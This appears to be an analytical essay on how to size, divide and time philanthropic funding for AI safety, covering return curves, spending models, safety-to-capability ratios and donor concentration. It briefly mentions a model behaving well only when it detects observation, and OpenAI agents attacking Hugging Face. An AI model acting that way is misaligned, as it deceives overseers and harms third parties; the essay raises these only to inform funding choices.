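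$\frac{dU}{dx} = \frac{dU}{ds} \times \frac{ds}{dx/x} \times \frac{1}{x}$

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness, with tractability measured for a 1% increase in resources instead of a doubling. The terms introduced on the right-hand side cancel out, so the equation is true whatever the returns look like. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that the equation therefore isn't informative on its own about the prospects of future work.

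With logarithmic returns, importance multiplied by tractability equals the weight $a_i$, so surveys that ask experts to rate both are in effect attempts to estimate these weights. But if "tractability" means what a fixed extra sum would achieve, the ratings already reflect how crowded the subfield is, and dividing them by current spending would count neglect twice.

In a talk, Cotton-Barratt compares good causes to seams of gold. The first prospector should go to a small seam that is easy to dig. The next ten should go to a large one, because by then most of the easy gold in the small seam is gone. Which seam should take priority depends on how much digging has already been done. Similarly, a small subfield can deserve the next grant without ever deserving a large share of the budget.

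People often justify giving a subfield little weight by calling it intractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a way to check such claims. It starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If a problem were ten times less tractable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, would give only a 10% chance of solving it, and most problems that are solvable at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling. By contrast, the scales 80,000 Hours uses span eight orders of magnitude for importance and six for neglectedness.

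Someone who thinks alignment theory is a hundred times less tractable than evaluations therefore needs a specific reason, such as the lack of any plan for making progress. Some researchers give that reason. One reader of the essay cited MIRI as seeing no promising way to approach the core problem of AI risk.

### The case for logarithmic returns

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that the returns of a whole field tend to be logarithmic over a reasonable range. It treats a field as a collection of separate problems of widely varying difficulty, and assumes that the hard ones are not reliably more valuable than the easy ones. Suppose a subfield has ten problems that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 each and ten that cost $1 million each, all equally useful. Solving the first ten costs $100,000, the next ten $1 million and the last ten $10 million.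 Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before for ten times the money, which is roughly how a logarithmic curve behaves.

Researchers don't always solve the easiest problems first. If they knew everything about the problems, they would start with the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and if they knew nothing, they might work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns in both cases, though the fit is looser when researchers work on everything at once. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would have halved it. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

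Historical evidence suggests that research has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. American approvals of new drugs followed the same pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so could other things, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain the drug figures. Nobody has been able to run the same test on AI safety because the field has no agreed list of first-rate discoveries to compare with its budget.

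*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that the familiar low-hanging fruit argument for logarithmic returns largely assumes its conclusion. That seems fair, because a logarithmic curve follows almost directly from the assumption that difficulty is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. The assumption is still a sensible default for funders who know little about a subfield, as long as they revise it when they learn more.

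Some subfields look less like a collection of problems than like one large problem, and nobody knows how hard it is. Cotton-Barratt models such a problem with a threshold. Work below the threshold achieves nothing, and work that reaches it solves the whole problem. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $x$ and $y$, the chance of a solution by the time total resources reach $z$ is

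$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$

If nobody has succeeded by then, one more unit of resources has a chance of about $1/(z \ln(y/z))$ of solving the problem.

For example, suppose that solving some alignment problem could cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, and that each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If funders have already spent $100 million without solving it, the next $5 million has roughly a 1% chance of doing so. Someone who felt sure that the solution cost $105 million would call that $5 million decisive, and someone who felt sure that it cost $1 billion would call it useless, but nobody knows the cost that precisely.

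Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turns this model into an estimate of the benefit per dollar. In its simplest version,

$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{pV}{S \ln(y/z)}$

where $V$ is the yearly benefit of having a solution, $S$ is current yearly spending, and $p$ is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has grown from $z$ to $y$. The formula contains the three familiar factors: importance is $V$, neglectedness is $1/S$, and tractability is $p/\ln(y/z)$.

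Cotton-Barratt applies the formula to nuclear fusion. He guesses that the yearly benefit would be $1 trillion, that yearly spending is $5 billion, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. This gives $22 of benefit for every dollar. If a 50% chance took ten thousand times as much spending instead of a hundred, the estimate would only fall by half, because the formula uses the logarithm of that multiple. This is why he thinks tractability may matter less than the other two factors, at least where a solution is possible and might turn out to be easy.

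The formula suits fusion better than AI safety because it measures the value of research by how much sooner a solution arrives. A fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still worth having, but a method for controlling dangerous AI systems may be worth nothing if it arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Where a late method would be worthless, funders should estimate how much the extra money raises the chance of finding a solution in time.

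### Where the formulas mislead

Dividing by current spending favours the smallest subfields, and at zero spending the logarithmic formula gives an infinite return. One fix is to replace $\ln(x_i)$ with $\ln(1 + x_i/c_i)$, where $c_i$ is roughly the scale at which returns start to diminish. The first dollar then has a finite value, and a subfield with a low enough weight gets nothing. This doesn't solve the deeper problem that low spending can be evidence of a low weight.

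If several well-informed funders have looked at a line of work and declined to pay for it, that should lower everyone's estimate of its value, perhaps by enough to cancel the advantage of its being neglected. How much lower depends on how many funders looked and what they wanted. Few people control AI safety philanthropy, so their lack of interest is weaker evidence than the refusal of a hundred venture capitalists would be. AI companies' refusal to fund advocacy for regulation is very weak evidence about its value.

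Oehlsen gives lead poisoning as an example of a problem neglected for a reason that doesn't affect whether work on it succeeds. Efforts to reduce it in poorer countries receive an estimated $10 million to $15 million a year, and she thinks they get so little partly because of where the victims live. In Bangladesh, researchers and the government cut the share of turmeric samples contaminated with lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

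Sometimes a field has no organisation to fund. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* described investigating adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and rejecting it after finding no organisation that worked on it. Donors could pay people to start one, but for now another million dollars would achieve very little.

A young subfield can also have rising returns. Another reader gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which were completely neglected when the virus emerged because nobody had spent anything on them. Raising spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference, but raising it from $1 million to $2 million would not, because neither of the smaller sums could have paid to vaccinate billions of people. On a smaller scale, a new line of AI safety research may need a laboratory, shared software and a few senior researchers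 before it can produce anything.

While returns are rising, the next dollar always looks like a poor investment, so funders have to judge the whole sum at once. In the example with weights of 5, 3 and 2, taking $15 million from the budget, once it is well divided, reduces the return by about 1.6 units. If a new subfield needs $15 million to get going, it should get the full sum if it would produce more than 1.6 units, and nothing otherwise. Giving it $2 million as a compromise would be the worst choice, unless the small grant showed whether the full sum was worth spending. Oehlsen concedes that her foundation's approach may overrate marginal changes and overlook basic science with no known path to impact, and much alignment theory fits that description.

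Even where returns diminish, they may do so more slowly than a logarithm. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work Cotton-Barratt cites, counted the first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows how slower curves can arise. If ways of spending money become more plentiful as their cost-effectiveness falls, following a power law, and funders take the best ones first, then

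$R_i'(x_i) = a_i x_i^{-\eta}$

When $\eta$ is 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling a subfield's funding halves its marginal return. When $\eta$ is 0.5, returns grow with the square root of funding, and doubling the funding cuts the marginal return by only 29%. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used an $\eta$ of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

The best split now gives each subfield money in proportion to $a_i^{1/\eta}$, so the slower returns diminish, the more money goes to the subfields with the highest weights. With square-root returns and the original weights of 5, 3 and 2, the best split of $100 million is $65.8 million, $23.7 million and $10.5 million. The $60 million for evaluations, which was too high under logarithmic returns, is now slightly too low. Two people who agree on the value of every subfield at equal funding can therefore disagree about which ones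 get too much, because they assume returns diminish at different rates.

In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he still leaned towards his own assumption for research breakthroughs, but that a power law might describe opportunities to *fund* research, since a funder who advertises can always find plenty of mediocre projects. Nobody has measured the exponent for any subfield of AI safety. In the example, only the verdicts on governance research and robustness hold for exponents of both 0.5 and 1, so they deserve more trust than the others, which depend on the choice of curve.

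### Subfields that depend on each other

The simple rule adds up the returns of separate subfields, but some subfields are worth little alone. Suppose evaluators find 80% of the dangerous flaws in a model, and developers know how to fix 10% of those, so that together they remove 8% of the flaws. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase that to 9%, while raising the repair rate to 20% would increase it to 16%. Ten extra points of repair are therefore worth eight times as much as ten of detection. If the two starting rates were reversed, detection would be worth eight times as much as repair.

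Nobody can therefore give evaluations a fixed weight without knowing how good developers are at fixing the problems that evaluations reveal. Marginal returns are still equal across subfields at the best split of funding, but funders have to estimate each subfield's return based on what the others can currently do, and revise the estimate when the others improve.

Reviewing grants one at a time can also hide good opportunities. If detection finds 10% of flaws and repair fixes 10% of those found, together they remove 1% of all flaws. Raising either rate to 20% would increase that to 2%, and raising both would increase it to 4%. A funder who considered the two applications separately would see a gain of one percentage point from each and might reject both, even though funding both would produce a gain of three.

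Detecting a flaw in a model can be useful even when the company can't fix it, because the company can still delay the release, and a regulator may be able to require a delay. Both governance work and technical research therefore make evaluations more valuable. If a funder cuts governance to pay for more testing, the tests may find flaws that nobody has to act on.

The value of the next dollar also depends on the order in which work is funded. Suppose a new way of reading a model's internal activity would cost $10 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, another $40 million would turn it into a safety test worth $80 million. A funder who pays for both stages at once spends $50 million for an expected benefit of $40 million. A funder who waits for the first result spends the $40 million only if the method works, which lowers the expected cost to $30 million for the same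 expected benefit. The second stage is therefore a bad use of money today, but may be an excellent one in two years if the first stage works.

However, if waiting for the first stage might mean that dangerous systems arrive before the second is finished, it can be right to start both at once and accept a 50% chance of wasting the $40 million.

### Backing several approaches

Investors diversify mainly because they prefer a steady return to a gamble with the same average. That reason doesn't apply to a donor who only wants to lower the chance of one catastrophe. If one grant is certain to cut the risk by 1 percentage point and another has a one in ten chance of cutting it by 10 points, the donor has no reason to prefer the first, because both reduce the overall chance of catastrophe by the same amount.

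Diminishing returns are one good reason to spread money across subfields. Another is that one approach can work when others fail. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, and the best safeguard fails 20% of the time. A funder can either improve that safeguard so that it fails 15% of the time, or pay for a second one that fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together only 6% of the time, so adding the second safeguard reduces the risk much more. If the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, the risk stays at 20%.

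The second safeguard is worth buying if it works in more than a quarter of the cases where the first fails, almost regardless of its overall success rate. An approach that most experts consider second-rate can therefore deserve money if it would still work when their favourite doesn't. Even a very good approach can be a poor purchase if it relies on the same assumption as everything else in the portfolio.

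Several AI safety methods share assumptions. Testing a model's behaviour and adjusting it until its outputs look right could both fail if the model behaves well only when it can tell it is being observed. Research on its internal activity might still reveal the problem. But all three would fail if a company racing its rivals ignored the findings. Only something outside the company, such as a liability law or an inspector with legal powers, would then help. A funder that supports ten technical approaches that all depend on the company's cooperation is therefore less diversified than one that supports three and a governance programme.

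Funders also gain from backing several approaches when they can later move money to whichever works best. This requires signs of success or failure early enough to act on. Evaluations may provide them within months, while a theoretical programme may show little for a decade.

Deep disagreement about the future is another reason. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later 2016 Update* (2016) describes a policy of "worldview diversification", which means putting significant money behind every worldview that the foundation finds highly plausible. Its staff usually doubt that they can compare grants in different causes, and when they do, they often give substantially to each cause, up to the point of "major diminishing returns". Oehlsen adds that a funder should take an opportunity that does an unusually large amount of good according to one plausible worldview and sacrifices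 little according to another.

Within AI safety, averaging over uncertainty already produces much of the spread in funding that worldview diversification is meant to achieve. Under logarithmic returns, a funder who thinks alignment theory is equally likely to have a weight of 10 or 0 should treat it like a subfield with a weight of 5, giving it a substantial share even though it may turn out to be useless. Worldview diversification is more useful when the funder has no common unit for averaging, for example when comparing human extinction with the suffering of AI systems. But someone must decide which worldviews are plausible, and a funder with a generous list can justify almost any grant.

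A small donor should usually put the whole gift into the best opportunity and let other donors balance the portfolio. If a field spends $1 billion a year, a gift of $100,000 barely changes the value of the next dollar in any subfield. A large foundation can't concentrate its giving this way, because its grants are big enough to change that value.

### Methods from health and energy research

A simple test of balance from public health is to compare the harm each problem causes with the money spent on it. Oehlsen reproduces a comparison of annual deaths with annual philanthropic and aid spending. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

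| Cause of death | Annual deaths | Philanthropy and aid | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.9 million | about $10 billion | about $11,000 |
| Malaria | 0.6 million | about $2.5 billion | about $4,200 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | about $2 billion | about $1,700 |
| Pesticide suicide | 0.1 million | under $5 million | under $50 |
| Lead exposure | 0.9 million | $10–15 million | $11–17 |
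| Air pollution in India | 1.7 million | $10–20 million | $6–12 |
| Alcohol | 2.4 million | $5–10 million | $2–4 |

A thousandfold gap is too large for rough data to explain, so the comparison shows funders where to look. It doesn't show that a dollar spent on alcohol would save more lives than a dollar spent on malaria, because the ratio combines importance with neglectedness and leaves out tractability. Oehlsen calls tractability the hardest criterion to assess and finds that many possible causes fall into a vague middle range on it.

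Someone could draw up the same table for AI safety by listing the ways a catastrophe might happen, estimating the expected harm from each, and dividing by what funders spend on preventing it. The table would at least reveal any danger that everyone considers serious but no one funds work to prevent. But the harm estimates would be judgements, and even in public health, where researchers have death certificates and blood tests, published estimates of annual deaths from lead range from 0.9 million to 5.5 million. Spending would also be hard to divide, because a subfield such as interpretability bears on several dangers at once. With both harm and spending this uncertain, small differences between the ratios would be meaningless.

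Energy researchers use a technique called expert elicitation to estimate return curves. They ask specialists to forecast a measurable result, such as the cost of electricity from a new type of solar panel, under several levels of research funding. Each specialist gives a range with probabilities instead of a single figure. The researchers then feed the forecasts into a model of the energy system to estimate what each budget would be worth. Unlike a single rating of importance, the results can show that a technology needs a minimum sum to make progress or that more money stops helping beyond a certain point.

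For AI safety, the equivalent would be to ask interpretability researchers what they could achieve with $50 million, $100 million or $200 million a year, and to ask people outside the subfield the same question, since specialists have an interest in giving optimistic answers. Both groups would need a concrete result to forecast. AI safety has no measure equivalent to the cost of electricity, but a narrower one might do, such as the share of planted flaws that auditors could find in a new model within a week.

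## How large the whole budget should be, and when to spend it

So far we have treated the total budget as fixed. To judge whether spending is too high or too low in absolute terms, we need a rule for setting that total. The economists' rule is to keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one dollar.

Setting the budget requires putting a dollar value on reducing risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of all of them dying by at least 1 in 3.4 million. This leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born. It is hard to find out whether $1 billion would reduce the risk by that much.

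### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by staying at home, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and at the end of the period a single gamble decides whether everyone dies. The best share of income to spend on safety, $s$, satisfies

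$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$

where $\delta$ is the chance of extinction, $\eta$ is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a 1% risk and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and the best share is slightly less.

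The full version needs an assumption about how risk responds to money:

$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how well spending works. Jones sets $\alpha$ by guessing how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on it. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, the danger is ten years away, and future generations get no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

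| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. Ineffective spending isn't worth much, and when spending is very effective, a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. One percent of American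 GDP is about $290 billion, more than 150 times the $1.85 billion that the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026.

However, these results look too high for the inputs. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because the equation behind the table includes only one year's cost for ten years of spending.

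Charging for all ten years has exactly the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, so after the correction the baseline risk of 1% justifies none either. The 15.8% figure now applies to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure to a risk of 5%. Those risks match the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, which were 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The case for very large spending therefore still holds for people who accept those medians, but not for people who think the risk is 1% and share Jones's other assumptions. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still claims that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP.

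Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that even at the low risk they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and they call current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so their figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, and an extra dollar of spending may reduce the risk very little.

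None of this depends on caring about the distant future. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that a democratic government can't use an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### Ratios of safety to capabilities

A simpler standard ties safety spending to spending on AI itself. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence, over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both and models what happens when a company moves computing power into safety.

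How large a safety budget looks depends on what it is compared with. In Gan's starting scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety therefore gets 5% of all computing power, 9% of research computing power, or a tenth as much as capability research. The date of the comparison also matters. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the stock it owned on the day of a pledge would be only about 1% of its stock four years later.

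A company can also reach a given ratio in different ways. To give safety a third of its research computing, the company in Gan's scenario could move 13 percentage points of its total computing power from capabilities to safety. Or it could leave capability research alone and take 20 points from customers, which would bring safety to 25% of the total. Only the first option slows the arrival of more dangerous systems.

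Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the company's exposure to the risks at each level and makes customers wait for better models. Gan finds that safety research should take computing power from customers if they will get more than 63.5% of it once capability research is finished, and from both customers and capability research if they will get less. The better source also depends on how computing power is split at the start. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, Gan finds that capability research is the better source.

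In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months of fastest progress and the company uses the freed computing power early for safety work. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they can't justify any particular ratio.

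Spending ratios are most useful as commitments, because a regulator can check the share a company spends on safety more easily than it can estimate marginal returns. A company that reports this share every year under the same definition will also find it hard to hide a decline. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods work loses little, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. But safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and a company under pressure to spend a third on safety could make up most of that share by relabelling the work that makes its models follow instructions.

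A ratio also doesn't show what more money would achieve. If capabilities spending doubles, a fixed ratio requires safety spending to double, whether or not anyone has good projects ready. And a company could reach one third without studying the subjects that Delaney, Guest and Williams found companies likely to neglect.

### Early money and late money

The right total also depends on the year. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts work on existential risk by when it does the most good. The case for waiting is what he calls "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway.

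Several things favour working early. A change of course is worth more the sooner it comes, and so is a lasting improvement in skills or organisation. Early work can also attract more people, and Ord thinks an hour spent building the movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, which takes years however many people are available, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

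Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might have ten times the value. That was a reason to do field-building and strategy before technical research. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most eminent. Twelve of those years have passed, and researchers can now test their methods on powerful models. By the same reasoning, technical research deserves a much larger share today than it did in 2014.

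How much larger the budget should be depends on when transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Ord, argues that the evidence is too thin to settle the date. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord that year, reports that Ord wants a balanced portfolio, though he sees advantages in work aimed at an early arrival because it is more concrete and more neglected. A fund that put everything into 18-month projects would have little to show if transformative AI took 20 years.

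### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the timing question into a calculation. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers. With only research, their model reduces to three equations:

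$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x$

$\frac{dR}{dt} = x^{\eta}$

$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(R-R_0)}}\,dt$

The funder's money $M$ grows at the rate $r$ and shrinks by the amount $x$ spent each year. Spending adds to the stock of research $R$, with diminishing returns when $\eta$ is below 1. The fraction in the last line is the chance that AGI turns out well, which rises along an S-shaped curve as research accumulates. The probability that AGI arrives at time $t$ is $p(t)$. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes $U$, the overall chance of success.

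In the full model, influence loses half its value in about three years, much faster than research does, and competition makes it more expensive over time. Returns to spending within a single year diminish steeply, so doubling that year's budget speeds up the growth of research by only 23% and of influence by only 15%. These diminishing returns are a strong reason to spread spending over many years.

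The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. A range means that Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% at most, below every figure in the table. The S-shaped curve explains why the hard problem has both the highest and the lowest rates. A funder with little time has to spend heavily at once to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can save until it has enough money to get there. The gain from better timing also varies widely. Compared with spending 4% a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty if AGI arrives around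 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem if it arrives around 2050.

The inputs to Cook and Corlouer's model are guesses. Cook wrote of spending "at least five minutes" thinking about each one, and sometimes no more. Comparing the model with Jones's gives a sense of how much the inputs matter. Cook and Corlouer's funder starts with $4 billion, and another $400 million would raise the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, or almost 4 points per billion. With Jones's baseline inputs, $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million, which is smaller by a factor of about 300,000. The first estimate would justify enormous spending, while the second falls short of the break-even point of 1 in 3.4 million.

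The comparison is a little unfair to Jones, who was thinking about sums thousands of times larger, where returns should be lower. But it shows that disagreement about the right total is mostly disagreement about what safety work achieves. Better information about when AGI will arrive is worth less. In Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a funder who learns that AGI is coming sooner than expected and adjusts the spending schedule gains 40%.

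Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. If universities and companies will solve most of the problem anyway, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that money grows smoothly, at 20% a year at first. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as the effective altruism movement's wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month.

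### What the largest funder thought of its own pace

Open Philanthropy later accepted part of the criticism that it spent too slowly. A critic on the EA Forum had complained that it gave surprisingly little support to technical safety, and Favaloro, who made technical grants at the foundation, replied that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited its technical giving too much over the previous year or two. The foundation had struggled to hire people with the technical knowledge to judge proposals. But when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

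If there were too few grantmaking staff, good projects went without money, whereas more money would have done little at the time if the shortage was of projects. The two shortages can occur together, because grantmakers also find founders and help them plan new organisations. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, more than doubled its combined giving to technical safety, security and field-building between 2024 and 2025, so it could evidently find more to fund when it tried, though it may also have lowered its standards.

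Good Ventures set its overall pace of spending on a different basis from Cook and Corlouer's. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it was approaching the rate that would let its founders give away their fortune in their lifetimes. That timescale is reasonable for malaria or farm animal welfare, but it could be far too long for AI safety if most of the risk comes in the next ten years.

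### The Anthropic listing

The amount of money available changed in November 2026. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

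Its 5,300 employees may give large sums too, and the company matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. But many can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027, so little of this money could reach grantees before then.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

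Both forecasts cover giving to every cause, from global health to animal welfare. One Anthropic co-founder's first reported gift, for example, will go to a savings programme for American children. If AI safety received 5% of $37 billion, it would get $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the bulletin's funders expected to give in 2026. Increasing the field's budget tenfold would take 45% of the new giving. Nobody knows which share is closer to what the field will receive.

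A pledge is also a poor guide to when money will reach grantees. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the Associated Press report, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Donated shares can also sit in a charitable account for years. A subfield therefore has good reason to prepare for more money, but the rise in planned giving is only weak grounds for long commitments such as a ten-year lease.

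### Donors who own the same shares

Most of these donors hold their wealth in one industry, and many hold it in one company. Stan says outside scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood depends for funding on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

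Suppose a thousand donors together own $20 billion of AI shares and give away 10% of their value each year. If the share price falls by 60%, their annual giving drops from $2 billion to $800 million. Having many donors doesn't protect a grantee from this drop, because the donors all lose money at once. AI companies would probably cut their own safety staff at the same time, so grantees couldn't count on these companies to fill the gap.

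One argument for keeping the shares is that they should do best if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work may be most urgent, and worst if progress stalls and the danger recedes. A donor who sold them all and bought government bonds would have less to give if AI advanced quickly.

But AI shares can fall while the danger stays the same or grows. Investors might sell Anthropic shares because a foreign rival had overtaken the company, or because an AI system had caused a disaster. A donor who held only those shares would then have less to give just when the money could do the most good. A sensible compromise is to keep some shares and sell enough to cover grants already promised. Employees can't do that until their restrictions on selling end, so grantees should treat employees' promises as less certain than cash.

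Some subfields are more exposed than others to one company's share price. Governments pay for much of the testing of AI systems, and their budgets don't follow that price. Advocacy depends almost entirely on philanthropists. They also have a conflict of interest, because a law that slows AI development could reduce their fortunes. Some will fund campaigns for such laws anyway, but a subfield is likely to receive less than it should if its funders would lose money when it succeeds.

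### How much money a subfield can use

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a subfield can use well in a given time, given its people, managers and ideas. A tenfold increase on $1.85 billion a year would add $16.65 billion. At the old estimate of $300,000 for each full-time researcher, that would pay for more than 55,000 more researchers. MATS, one of the main training programmes, takes about a hundred people a year.

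Grantmakers are even scarcer, with Hazell (2026) estimating in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. If they divided $1.85 billion equally, each would allocate $31 million to $62 million. With ten times the budget, each would have to allocate $310 million to $620 million. They could manage that only by making far larger grants, which favours organisations that are already big.

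Funders can pay to build some capacity in advance. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent part of 2026 setting up a supply of phones at about $15 each so that it could reach many more people if donations rose. In AI safety, the equivalent would be training managers and renting computing power before grants arrive. Computers are much quicker to obtain than experienced managers, so subfields that run large experiments can expand sooner than subfields such as alignment theory or legal research, which depend on a few experts.

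A tenfold increase in the budget can change which subfields are short of money. In the previous section's example, evaluations had a weight of 5, governance research 3 and robustness 2, and the budget was $100 million. Governance got $10 million and should have had $30 million. Suppose the budget grows to $1 billion in the same proportions, so that governance gets $100 million. If governance can use only $90 million this year, it has gone from badly underfunded to slightly overfunded. The best split is now $90 million for governance, $650 million for evaluations and $260 million for robustness.

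Governance research still has the highest marginal return up to its limit, more than four times that of evaluations. Raising the limit by $1 million would therefore be very valuable, and the money should go to whoever can train and organise governance researchers. Field-building, which the example left out, may have become the subfield most in need of money.

The order can also change without capacity limits, if returns diminish faster in some subfields than in others. Suppose two subfields should each get $50 million of a $100 million budget, but returns grow with the logarithm of spending in the first and with the square root of spending in the second. If the budget were $1 billion, the first should get $200 million and the second $800 million. An equal split would give the first $300 million too much.

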